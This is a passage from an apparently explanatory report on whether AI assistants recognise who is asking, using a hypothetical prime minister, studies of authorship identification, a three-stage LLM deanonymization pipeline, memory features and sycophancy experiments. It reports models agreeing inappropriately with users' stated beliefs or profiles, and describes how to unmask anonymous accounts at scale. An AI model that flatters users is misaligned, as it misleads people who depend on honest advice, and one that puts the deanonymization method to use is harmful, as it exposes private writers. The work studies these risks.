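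### How often the model names the wrong person

Trials like Piper's show that a model can sometimes name a particular person from a particular text. They can't establish how often this happens for writers in general, partly because people who get a startling result are more likely to post about it. Piper's tests also measure only how often Claude names her when she wrote the text, not how often it names her when somebody else did. If it answered "Kelsey Piper" to every thoughtful unpublished essay that came with a request to guess the author, its correct answers would be very weak evidence that it recognises her writing.

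A model could plausibly recognise an individual from writing style. One of Piper's readers suggested that Claude had learned to associate this guessing game with her. Piper also tried passages by friends who have published little under their own names. Claude couldn't identify them, but for one friend it named two other members of the same private chat group, including Piper. Those guesses were wrong but impressively close. She didn't test enough texts by other writers to show how common such errors are.

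Desai and colleagues tested whether models could identify a reviewer from a single anonymous review. One of them had chaired the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning and still had its 15,136 anonymous reviews, written by 3,342 reviewers. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names. The models saw one review at a time, with no candidate list and no web access, and had to give a name and a confidence level. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

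Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 27% of the texts from public sources. It seldom declined to give a name, so most of its misses were wrong names, but it usually gave these with low confidence. When its stated confidence was at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers were wrong names given with at least 80% confidence, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek.

These results suggest that Piper's experience was probably not a fluke and that Opus 4.8's failures probably did not mark a lasting change. Refusals still depend on how one accesses the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the API.

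### Matching profiles at scale

A stranger with more time than a chatbot has can do better by collecting everything that an anonymous account has posted. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated this in February 2026. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. A language model reads a person's posts and extracts whatever might identify them, such as jobs, places, interests and habits of writing.
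2. A search program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar people get similar lists, and retrieves the closest candidates.
3. A language model reasons over the shortlist, picks the best match and checks it, or abstains.

The full version adds a confidence score, so that the attacker can choose how sure to be before naming anyone.

To score the attack, the researchers needed people whose identities they already knew, so they used three datasets. The first linked 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, using links the owners had posted there. The researchers removed names and links from the forum accounts, then tried to match the accounts to the profiles. The second dataset divided the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and some smaller ones. The third split Reddit users' histories into two halves,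 separated by a year, and included 5,000 true matches among 10,000 candidates.

The attack did best in the LinkedIn test with 1,000 candidates. It correctly identified 68% of the people who had a match in the pool (its recall), and about 90% of the matches it returned were right (its precision). With 89,000 candidates, recall fell only to 55%. An older method that compared lists of attributes such as employers and cities had a recall of 0.1%. The attack worked much less well on discussions of films, with 8.5% recall at the same precision.

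Lermen and colleagues describe content as their main signal, and their search compares summaries that omit most of the original phrasing, so this is not a test of writing style. In the film test, the summaries contained only opinions on films. Disguising her punctuation would hardly protect Dahl from an attack like this.

The headline figure also assumes that everyone has a match in the pool. If only a fraction $\pi$ of people do, then

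$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + \pi \cdot \text{FMR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPIR}}$$

TPR is the recall. FMR is the share of people with a match for whom the attack picks the wrong one. FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody. Recall of 68% and precision of 90% imply an FMR of about 7.6%. If FPIR were 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and only one person in 100 had a match, precision would drop from 90% to about 12%. The attacker can raise precision by naming a match only when more confident. On the split Reddit histories, simpler versions of the attack kept 90% precision even when one person in 10,000 had a match, but recall was only about 9%.

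Wen and colleagues found the same effect when GPT-4-turbo judged whether pairs of newspaper articles had the same author. As the share of same-author pairs fell from 75% to 25%, the model's precision fell from 90% to 46%, while its recall stayed near 50%.

Someone trying to unmask a dissident mainly needs precision, meaning few false matches. Dahl should care more about recall, which is how often the assistant recognises her when she writes. The advice she gets is no worse if the assistant mistakes a hundred aides for her, but it may soften if the assistant recognises her. Writing formally might also soften it, even if the assistant doesn't recognise her.

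### A prime minister's prose

None of these studies tested the writing of a head of government. Desai and colleagues used reviews, research papers, fiction and Reddit comments, but no political speeches. Dahl differs from the people in those tests in several ways, some of which would make recognition easier and others harder.

Much of her enormous public record is other people writing about her. Well-known novelists usually have a lot of their own prose online, but a prime minister may not. Knowing of someone also isn't enough to recognise their writing. Opus 5.5 rated 385 of 565 Reddit accounts as familiar but recognised only 166 of those from their real comments.

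Someone else often writes the prose published under her name. If a speechwriter drafts Dahl's speeches, the model may have learned to associate the speechwriter's style with the name "Ingrid Dahl". It could then mistake the speechwriter for the prime minister, while her own hurried typing resembles nothing it has read. The evidence on ghostwriting is only indirect. Wen and colleagues repeated their test using only papers on which the researcher was first author, and so had probably done most of the writing. With five authors and the instruction to ignore topic, the accuracy of GPT-4-turbo's top pick rose from 53% to 67%, and that of an older Qwen model rose from 13% to 63%. This suggests that style is harder to attribute when several people write a text, but GPT-4-turbo showed no such gain under the ordinary prompt. Desai and colleagues found that models named the reviewer for only 1% to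 4% of the journal reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-written, which are also ghostwritten in a sense. Paraphrasing by a model also lowered recognition in most of their tests, though not to zero.

Often an aide will type the question. These studies don't cover that case either, but what happened with Piper's friends is suggestive. When Claude guessed wrong, it named better-known people in the same circle. An aide with no published writing is hard to identify, and the best-known person in an aide's circle is Dahl. The model would therefore name Dahl, who didn't type the question but is the person asking it.

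The effect of translation has been tested only once, on a small scale. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi found that the model named him about half the time from two short messages he had translated from Finnish. One mentions a list of about 20 Finns and the other uses AI research jargon. The result shows that translating a message doesn't make it anonymous. But the model may have identified him from the subject matter, so the test provides little evidence about whether a Finnish prose style remains recognisable in English.

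Researchers have come closest to testing the gap between private and public writing. The conference reviews, Piper's progress report and the blogger's e-mail were all private. Lermen and colleagues gave a model with web access transcripts of interviews in which scientists had talked to an AI about their past research. By the researchers' own judgment, the model correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists. Most of these tests used longer texts, and Fable 5.2 did worse on short ones, naming the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

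Dahl's question about the early election is only eleven words long and has almost no recognisable style, so a model that identified her from it would have to rely on its subject. If she pasted in a long draft, her style could matter a good deal.

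## Questions that only a head of state would ask

Suppose an aide retypes Dahl's question as plainly as possible: "Should I call an early election this spring?" The rewording removes Dahl's style and stated preference, but the subject still points to her.

A message's anonymity set is everyone who, as far as the model can tell, could have sent it. Almost anyone could ask how to boil an egg. If the model takes Dahl's question literally, only the few people who can bring about an election could have sent it, but the set is large again if the model allows for people who are merely imagining that they can.

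### How content narrows the field

A question about a power that belongs to one office quickly narrows down who could be asking, provided that the asker writes as the person who holds it. In December 2025, Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, during a meeting with Musk in the Oval Office, according to a TIME magazine passage quoted in Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026). Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Anyone following the news could have asked that, since Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats. But only Trump could seriously ask, "How would Venezuelans react if I ordered Maduro's capture?" His exact words aren't public, so nobody outside the room can say which version Grok received.

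When a head of state's power is in the news, many other people ask about it. Song reports in *野, 李대통령 '제미나이 국정'에 십자포화…"AI에 조속히 정권 이양하라"* that the South Korean lawmaker Joo Jin-woo responded to President Lee's "I asked Gemini" post with questions of his own, including what happens if a president pardons or paroles his own accomplice. Joo has no power to pardon anyone and was attacking the president, who does.

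A fact that isn't public can reveal the asker only if the model has something to check it against, such as a draft resignation letter in an attached folder. If Dahl writes that her finance minister will resign on Thursday, and the model can confirm it, perhaps six people could have sent the message. Without such evidence, a model usually can't tell a secret from an invention, because both are missing from its training data. The message could also have come from a novelist who made up the resignation.

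Dates and counterparts are easier to check. A leader might ask, "I have forty minutes with the Polish prime minister on Thursday. Should I raise the ferry dispute?" The model can infer that the asker is someone a prime minister would meet. If it can search the web, it may also find out who is visiting Warsaw that day.

The occasion of a speech can also identify the speaker. In November 2026, a photographer caught an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make Burnham's address to the Welsh Labour conference "a little more emotive" (Lloyd, 2026, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*). Downing Street said the aide had wanted feedback on a finished draft, and LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs after aide spotted using AI* reports that the suggestions were apparently not used. If the draft mentioned the conference, a model with access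 to its programme could have worked out whose speech it was, but would have been wrong to conclude that Burnham was typing.

Some phrases can reveal the asker's office. Burnham told the House of Commons that he had held "meetings with ministerial colleagues and others" that morning, which LBC describes as the traditional formula. A draft containing that line would suggest that a British prime minister was going to read it out, but not which one.

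A series of questions can identify the asker even if many people might ask each one. The model can assume that messages in the same conversation come from the same person, so the asker must belong to the anonymity set of every message. Suppose Dahl asks how to word a letter of condolence to a king, whether a bad knee will survive two hours of standing at a parade, and how long caretaker governments usually last. Very few people would ask all three in an afternoon, though plenty might ask any one of them. PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*, an article about the Swedish prime minister's use of chatbots, reports a critic's similar warning that an analyst can piece together a strategy "from small clues".

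### Measuring identity in bits

When everyone in an anonymity set of $N$ people is equally likely to be the asker, singling one of them out takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information, because each bit halves the set. For the whole world's population, and for the heads of government of 195 countries,

$$\log_2(8.2 \times 10^9) \approx 32.9 \qquad\qquad \log_2 195 \approx 7.6$$

Learning that the asker is a head of government provides about 25.3 bits, more than three quarters of the information needed to name her. A filter that deletes her name but leaves her office apparent withholds at most 7.6 bits.

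A few facts can supply those remaining bits. Suppose that 60 of the 195 can bring about an early election on their own authority, and that 6 of those lead three-party coalitions with two years left to run. The first fact supplies $\log_2(195/60) \approx 1.7$ bits and the second $\log_2(60/6) \approx 3.3$, which leaves 2.6 bits to separate the last six. If Dahl writes in a language that only one country uses, the language alone may identify Dahl among them.

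For deference, the last 7.6 bits may not matter at all, since a model can defer to the office without knowing who holds it.

### The same question in two systems

These calculations are simplified, because cues seldom rule people out completely. A student can write "Should I call an early election?" as an exercise, so the question makes it more likely that the asker is a leader but doesn't exclude anyone else. Bayes' rule again gives the odds that the asker is a leader, which are the starting odds multiplied by how many times more likely a leader is to ask the question than someone else. All the inputs are illustrative.

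Take a public chatbot with 1.2 billion users, 50 of whom are national leaders. The total is realistic, since Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) puts ChatGPT at over a billion active users. Suppose that everyone sends one message a day, and that a question like Dahl's makes up one in 100 of the leaders' messages but one in a million of everybody else's. It is then 10,000 times likelier from a leader, and the odds that a leader sent it are

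$$\frac{50}{1.2 \times 10^9} \times 10{,}000 = \frac{1}{2{,}400}$$

Leaders send one such question every two days, while other people send about 1,200 a day. The others are students writing essays on constitutional law, novelists working out a plot and people playing political strategy games. Even if a leader's message were a million times more likely than anyone else's to contain a particular question, the odds that a leader had sent it would be only 1 to 24.

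Now take a system inside the prime minister's office with 40 users, Dahl and 39 aides, who all send equally many messages. The question is much weaker evidence here, because aides also think about elections for a living and may phrase a question from her point of view. Suppose it is only 20 times likelier from Dahl than from an aide:

$$\frac{1}{39} \times 20 = \frac{20}{39}$$

That is a probability of 34%. If the message's style is also five times as likely to come from Dahl as from an aide, and the two cues are independent, the odds rise to 100 to 39, a probability of 72%.

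| | Public chatbot | Prime minister's office |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.2 billion | 40 |
| Leaders among them | 50 | 1 |
| Odds of a leader before the question | 1 to 24 million | 1 to 39 |
| How much likelier the question is from a leader | 10,000 times | 20 times |
| Probability of a leader after the question | 0.04% | 34% |
| The same, with a style cue worth a factor of 5 | 0.2% | 72% |

The factor for the question is 500 times smaller in the prime minister's office than on the public chatbot, but the resulting probability is about 800 times higher, so where the adviser is deployed matters at least as much as how the question is worded.

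The 72% figure assumes that the two cues are independent and that Dahl uses the system as much as her aides do. Either assumption could easily be wrong. If terse messages are common from anyone who asks about decisions, the style might multiply the odds by only 2, and the probability would be 51%. If Dahl sends only one message in 400, both cues together bring the probability to just 20%.

A leader may hardly use an AI adviser herself. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025, according to a freedom of information response described by Tech.eu. A government spokesperson said that AI tools support the work they direct. In an office like that, many of the questions aides type are really the minister's. A model estimating whose decision it is advising on should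 start from the share of questions asked on her behalf, which could be well over one in 40.

Counting the people in the anonymity set misses all this. At 72%, all 40 users could still have sent the message, so the set is as large as it was at the start. A better measure is the entropy, which weights each person $i$ by the probability $p_i$ that they are the asker:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

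When the model puts 72% on Dahl and spreads the rest evenly over the aides, $H$ is about 2.3 bits, down from 5.3 when all 40 people were equally likely. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among about five equally likely people.

A model can start from odds of 1 to 39 only if something in its input, such as the operator's standing instruction, reveals where it is running. Otherwise the same model on the same computers might reasonably treat the user as a member of the public. On a system that thousands of officials share with the head of their department, the starting odds would be much lower than in Dahl's office but far higher than on a public chatbot. The US Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management all use Grok to some extent, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

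A model might ignore how rare prime ministers are, take "Should I call an early election?" at face value and answer as if a prime minister had asked. The novelist would then get whatever deference Dahl gets. The low probability of the asker being a prime minister on the public chatbot is reassuring only if the model takes base rates into account. How much the advice shifts at a given probability is a separate question.

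### What politicians have typed

The ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor as technology secretary, offer a rare chance to try this on real questions. *New Scientist* obtained some of his exchanges under freedom of information law, as The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* reports. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) reproduces seven of his questions with the answers.

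Kyle began the first one with his full title and country, then asked which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience. A simple blind would delete the title but might well leave the end of the question, where he asked for podcasts "appropriate for my ministerial responsibilities". That phrase alone reveals his rank. Removing "ministerial" as well would leave a question that any author promoting a book might ask.

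His second question, which of those podcasts had the most listeners, contains no clue to the asker. But the model's input also includes its previous answer, which ChatGPT had begun by repeating Kyle's title. If a blinded version of the first question still contained "ministerial", the answer might address the asker as a minister, and that guess would then be part of the input for every later question.

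Kyle's other five questions don't mention his office. He asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion means (twice, in slightly different words), how to explain antimatter to someone without a scientific background, and how to explain "quantum" succinctly. A consultant could have asked about AI adoption, and a parent helping with homework could have asked about antimatter. Together the questions match his department's responsibilities, so someone who already knew that the asker was a British minister could probably guess which one. To someone who didn't know that, the questions would fit a science podcaster about as well.

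Most of these prompts would therefore be anonymous without Kyle's title, which counts against the claim that everything a leader types identifies them. Other politicians also report asking ordinary questions. According to The Korea Times, US senator Tommy Tuberville told *The Washington Post* that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about Medicare and Medicaid. Millions of patients have the same questions about these public health insurance programmes.

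Kyle's seven prompts aren't enough to tell how often ministers ask revealing questions, because the release covers only what he wrote in his official capacity. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had refused an earlier request for his entire ChatGPT history. In none of the seven does Kyle ask whether to take a major decision, where softened advice could do real damage. Hiding his identity would work well for the antimatter question, but a deferential answer there could have done him little harm.

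The questions Trump put to Grok would be a much better test. In October 2026, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, demanded that the White House preserve Trump's and his aides' official exchanges with chatbots as presidential records. A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps every record the law requires, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). According to the same article, no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation in which US forces seized Maduro a few weeks after the meeting. Grok reportedly answered that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate Maduro's downfall. Trump may have hoped to hear that, but the answer isn't good evidence of sycophancy, because celebrations did follow, according to the TIME passage.

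### How wording reveals the asker's opinion

A question can reveal what an anonymous asker thinks. One way is through a presupposition, an assumption in the question that any direct answer accepts. When Kyle asked "Why is AI adoption so slow in the UK small and medium business community?", he presupposed that it was slow. ChatGPT agreed in its first sentence that adoption had been "relatively slow" and then gave ten reasons, without addressing what it was slow compared with. Adoption may well have been slow, but Kyle would not have learned from this answer if it wasn't.

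One of the ten reasons was a lack of government support. ChatGPT softened this by first noting that the government had launched initiatives, but that many businesses didn't know about them. That could be tact towards a minister or simply an accurate description. We can't tell which from a single reply, because no one else, such as a shopkeeper, asked the same question.

A question can also leave out options. "Should I call the election this spring or wait until autumn?" doesn't include serving the full term. The choice of verb matters too. Someone who asks what would happen if American forces "arrested" Maduro probably takes a different view of the operation from someone who writes "kidnapped". In Joo's question about pardons, the noun "accomplice" implies that the president has committed a crime. Joo reported that, according to Gemini, pardoning an accomplice could be grounds for impeachment.

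Loaded words also help to identify the asker. Few of Lee's supporters would write "accomplice", so the word removes many of them from the anonymity set. Identity and opinion are therefore harder to hide separately, because a question without its author's name may still show which side the author is on.

Lee's exchange with Gemini is the nearest thing to a public experiment on wording. He said he had quoted Gemini to show how weak his critics' argument was and not because he didn't know the law, according to OhmyNews's *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기"* (2026), so he had a firm view by the time he posted the answer. The answer, reproduced in UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026), describes the opposing view as sophistry and a dangerous idea. Lee may have asked for a rebuttal, since that would be a strange way to answer a neutral question, but this is a guess because his prompt remains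 unpublished.

The South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo then asked Gemini a plainer question, whether it was right to have the heads of investigative agencies sit in on cabinet meetings. ifeng's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026) reports that Gemini called this uncommon under the cabinet's rules and said such officials were not, in principle, among those who attend. This may be compatible with the seemingly opposite answer Lee posted, which cites a rule that lets the heads of important agencies attend if the prime minister designates them. Gemini may have emphasised the exception for Lee and the default for the newspaper.

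One answer to each question isn't enough to show that the wording caused the difference. It could also be due to chance, or to memory or settings that Lee's account had and the newspaper's didn't. A proper comparison would ask both questions many times from a fresh account.

Rewriting can remove much of the opinion from a question. The first example below is Kyle's real prompt, and the second is a less guarded version of Dahl's.

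| Original question | What it reveals | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| "Why is AI adoption so slow in the UK small and medium business community?" | The asker believes that adoption is slow | "How widely do small and medium-sized UK businesses use AI compared with similar firms elsewhere, and what explains any difference?" |
| "Do I let the Greens sabotage my budget until autumn, or call an election this spring?" | The asker blames the Greens, has ruled out compromise and seems to favour spring | "One party in a three-party coalition has voted against a budget it had agreed to. What are the arguments for and against amending the budget, finding a new partner, governing as a minority, and holding an election in spring, in autumn or on the scheduled date?" |

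The second rewrite replaces "sabotage" with a statement of what the Greens did. Deleting the word would have left out a fact the model needs, that the Greens had agreed to the budget before voting against it. But the new version also mentions a three-party coalition and a broken agreement, which narrow down the country, so hiding Dahl's opinion has made her easier to identify. A more general question would make her harder to identify, but the advice would be somewhat worse. Whoever does the rewriting also chooses which options to list, so an aide who dreads an election could influence the answer by adding three alternatives to an election.

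Sometimes a leader reveals an opinion in order to have it challenged. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, says he asks chatbots questions such as what others have done and whether his side should think the complete opposite, according to PC Gamer. To get a useful answer to the second question, he has to tell the model what his side thinks, so a filter that hid the opinion would ruin the question. But by asking it he also shows that he wants disagreement, and a model eager to please him would have to offer some.

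## How memory and personalization tell the model who is asking

Once Peter Kyle's title is removed, nothing in his question about antimatter hints at who he is. But if ChatGPT had stored a note that this user runs a government department, the model could receive that note with the antimatter question and with everything else he asked. Removing identifying details from each message would leave the note in place, because it isn't part of the message.

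### How an old remark gets into a new prompt

When a chatbot remembers something about a user, the model itself doesn't change. Other software saves a piece of text and adds it to the model's input later. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe the main parts of such a system, which works roughly like this:

1. A language model reads a conversation and extracts short statements about the user. If Dahl mentions her briefings while planning her week, it might write, "Prefers briefings before cabinet on Tuesdays."
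2. The system stores the statement under her account. Mem0, a commercial memory product, keeps plain text. Its competitor Zep links the statements in a graph, and another, MemOS, adds details such as the period a statement applies to.
3. When she sends a new message, the system retrieves either everything it has stored about her or only what a search finds relevant.
4. It inserts the retrieved statements into the prompt, for example as a bulleted list above her question.

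Searching for relevant statements protects Dahl less than one might hope. Although the search would probably leave out the Tuesday briefings when she asks how to boil an egg, it would probably include them when she asks about an election, where deference could do the most damage.

Some systems keep one running profile instead of a list. Jiang and colleagues built one that divides a user's history into chunks and rewrites the profile after each:

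$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1})$$

Here $C_i$ is the latest chunk of conversation, $M_{i-1}$ is the profile so far and $f_\theta$ is the language model that combines them. The profile is limited to about 2,000 tokens, and the model writes it before the user's next request arrives. Facts that could help with almost any request are therefore worth keeping, and a user's job is an obvious candidate. The profile seems to lose little useful information. A small model that Jiang and colleagues trained to use it matched replies to users' unstated preferences 55% of the time, compared with 53% for one trained to read the full history, which was 16 times as long.

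Dahl doesn't have to describe herself for any of this to happen. People mostly use chatbots as tools, and an e-mail they ask one to polish can reveal what they study or where they are going tomorrow. The system can also attribute details to the wrong person. Jiang and colleagues included messages written by third parties in their dataset because chatbots confuse these with the user's own. If an aide spends a week polishing Dahl's letters, the chatbot could record that the aide is a prime minister.

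### One line about Tuesdays

Dahl's staff might filter her message before it leaves the office, but the chatbot company's software adds the stored line "Prefers briefings before cabinet on Tuesdays" afterward. Even a filter at the company's end might not remove that line, because it contains no name, title or opinion.

To see how much the line gives away, return to the public chatbot with 1.2 billion users, where Dahl's question alone left the odds that a leader had sent it at 1 to 2,400. Suppose that 10 of the 50 leaders have a stored line like hers, and so do 12,000 of the other users. If both groups ask such questions as often as before, the odds become

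$$\frac{10 \times 1/100}{12{,}000 \times 1/1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{0.1}{0.012} \approx 8.3$$

or a probability of 89%.

That is too high, because the 12,000 aren't typical users. Most of them presumably work in or around a cabinet, and they ask about elections more often than other people. If one in 10,000 of their messages is a question like Dahl's, they send 1.2 such questions a day between them, the odds drop to 1 to 12, and the probability is about 8%. All these inputs are made up, and the answer depends heavily on the one-in-10,000 rate. But even 8% is nearly 200 times the 0.04% estimated from the question alone.

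If the line accompanies a question about eggs, the chance that the user is a national leader is only about one in 1,200. But the user very probably works near the top of a government, which may be enough to make the model defer.

### What ChatGPT's settings switch off

A blind has to deal with several sources of information about a ChatGPT user. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings. One covers details the user has asked ChatGPT to remember, and the first example is the user's name. The other covers whatever ChatGPT can use from past chats. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* adds that remembered information can also be in files and connected apps. BGR also includes custom instructions, the standing requests that a user writes in the settings.

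| Source | What it could contain in Dahl's case | How her staff could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | "User's name is Ingrid" | Delete the memory and the chat it came from, or switch the setting off |
| Past chats, including archived ones | A draft of her speech to parliament | Delete the chats, or switch the setting off |
| Memory summary | "Leads a three-party coalition" | Correct or delete it |
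| Files in the library | A polling memo | Delete them |
| Connected apps, such as mail or a calendar | "Cabinet, 9:00" every Tuesday | Disconnect the app |
| Custom instructions | "Keep it short, I read these between votes" | Clear the text |

Deleting a fact from one source can leave it in another. According to OpenAI, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and deletions don't take effect immediately. Dahl's staff also can't verify the blinding by reading the memory summary, because it may omit details that ChatGPT can still draw on, according to an OpenAI warning reported by AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party guide.

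The rules for temporary chats seem to have changed. When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, it announced in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that temporary chats "won't use memory". AI Toolbox, which checked its guide against OpenAI's help pages on 27 September 2026, says a temporary chat never creates or updates memories but can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. An aide who relied on the 2024 announcement could paste the blinded question into a temporary chat and send Dahl's profile with it.

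Jain and colleagues note that the Meta AI app tailors its replies using what people do on Facebook and Instagram, where politicians are often very active. Account details can also reach a model without any memory feature, as they did in Claude Code. A private mode can exclude only what the company has stored, so it did not stop Claude from naming Kelsey Piper.

These leaks will probably become more reliable as products improve. ChatGPT now has a background process, "dreaming", that picks out useful information from a user's past chats. OpenAI measured ChatGPT's recall of facts at 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

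### Stored opinions

Memory can also bring back an opinion that someone has removed from a question. Suppose Dahl told the assistant in June that voters reward governments for calling early elections, and it replied that the record is mixed. In October her staff send a neutral question. If the system stored "Believes early elections help the government" but not the assistant's reply, the model receives her opinion again along with the question.

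Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested this kind of failure with beliefs that were plainly wrong. They took 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral dilemmas from existing datasets. For each question, a language model invented a misconception that pointed to a wrong answer, and for each dilemma, a personal norm that seemed to justify the immoral choice. Two models then acted out a short chat in which the user expressed that misconception or norm. The model under test then answered the original question with no history, with the whole chat, or with only the memories that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted from the chat.

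Their measure of sycophancy is the share of questions the model got right with no history on which it switched to the user's wrong answer:

$$P(y_i = y_i^* \mid y_i^0 = \hat{y}_i)$$

Here $y_i^0$ is the model's answer to question $i$ with no history, $\hat{y}_i$ is the right answer, $y_i^*$ is the wrong answer that the user's belief supports, and $y_i$ is the model's answer in the situation being tested.

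On the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole chat, 18.1% with memories from Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. With Mem0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 40.2%, up from 1.6% with the chat, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8%. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. That difference is a problem for Dahl, because whether to call an election is more like a moral dilemma than a chemistry problem.

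On the dilemmas, Mem0 added an average of only 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens, to each question. Those few dozen words affected GPT-5.2 about seven times as much as the conversation they came from.

The most likely explanation is that the extraction step records what the user believes and drops what the assistant said about it. When the simulated assistant argued with the user instead of supporting them, Mem0's sycophancy rate barely changed (43.7% to 42.1%), while Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user then conceded the point, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. The wording around the memories also affected sycophancy. Pasting the full chat into the prompt that normally introduces memories produced a rate of 21.4%, compared with 12.6% under a minimal prompt. So a model may treat text differently just because the prompt presents it as something known about the user.

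Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies, all on Mem0, and also checked that the system could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Accuracy on recall questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extraction from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
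| Prose summary in place of extracted memories | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as ordinary memories, so compression doesn't seem to be the problem. Neither of the two better remedies is ready for use. Extracting memories from the assistant's messages often recorded the assistant's correction as the user's belief, and the summaries could not be updated when a user changed their mind. More importantly for blinding, all three remedies deal only with false beliefs. A fair and complete summary of Dahl's conversations might make the model argue with her more, but it would still identify her.

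### Whether profiles make models more agreeable

In the two-week study by Jain and colleagues, students had real conversations with a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the asker to be in the wrong. In one conflict, a traveller with a European visa spends a 17-hour layover in a hotel while a friend without a visa stays in the airport. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the asker had done anything wrong.

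Without history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. A memory profile was associated with an increase of 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Full conversations were associated with smaller increases of 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Llama 4 Scout's rate was 25 points higher with the conversations but did not change significantly with a profile, though the researchers had to discard 38% of its conversation histories because they made it produce gibberish.

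The study gives some reason to doubt that a profile works by showing the model who the user is. The researchers asked Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini to describe each student's personality, and the students rated the descriptions. Models that had understood a student better weren't significantly more agreeable towards them. The students' gender and politics made no significant difference either. Unlike the conversations, the profile also came with instructions to work out the user's "key personality traits" and use them in the reply. As Jain and colleagues suggest, these instructions could account for much of the gap.

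Understanding the student did matter for explanations of possible government policies, on subjects such as abortion and trade, which students rated by how closely they matched their own views. Going from no guess about a student's politics to a very accurate one raised the rating by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Many histories gave the models little basis for a guess. In one example from the survey, a model declined to guess because the student had discussed only statistics, programming and professional correspondence. Dahl's history would very likely give a model enough information to guess.

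Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and more controlled experiment, published in October as *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote a set of 3,298 test messages called SycoDrift, each designed to get a model to agree with a claim made by one of 953 synthetic personas from the dataset by Jiang and colleagues. A grading model judged whether each reply agreed where it should have corrected or qualified the claim. This "inappropriate agreement" can be indirect, for example when a model tells someone who thinks vaccines cause autism that the science is "still debated". The same grading method matched the majority view of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples.

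The researchers put different material before the messages and sent them to 14 models. A "matched" profile is a one-paragraph description of the persona they had written the message for, and a "mismatched" profile describes someone as different from that persona as possible.

| What the model received before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matched profile | +6.97 |
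| Mismatched profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
| The persona's own conversations | +1.70 |
| A different persona's conversations | +2.2 |
| Half persona conversation, half technical questions | +2.55 |
| Technical questions only | −1.45 |
| Matched profile, then technical questions | +2.42 |
| Matched profile, then the persona's own conversations | +3.53 |

The matched profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A mismatched profile had almost no effect, so a description of a person has to fit the message to make much difference. This is better evidence that a profile's content matters than the student study offers, because that study had no mismatched profiles.

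The effect of the conversations is harder to explain by recognition of the user. They raised agreement without any profile, and another person's conversations, from which the model couldn't have recognised the user, raised it slightly more than the persona's own. More probably, a long stretch of friendly, personal talk makes the model more agreeable when it answers the next message. A little personal talk seems to be enough, since conversations that were only about 10% personal had nearly the same effect as those that were half personal. Length isn't the cause, because technical questions of the same length, about 32,000 tokens, slightly lowered agreement.

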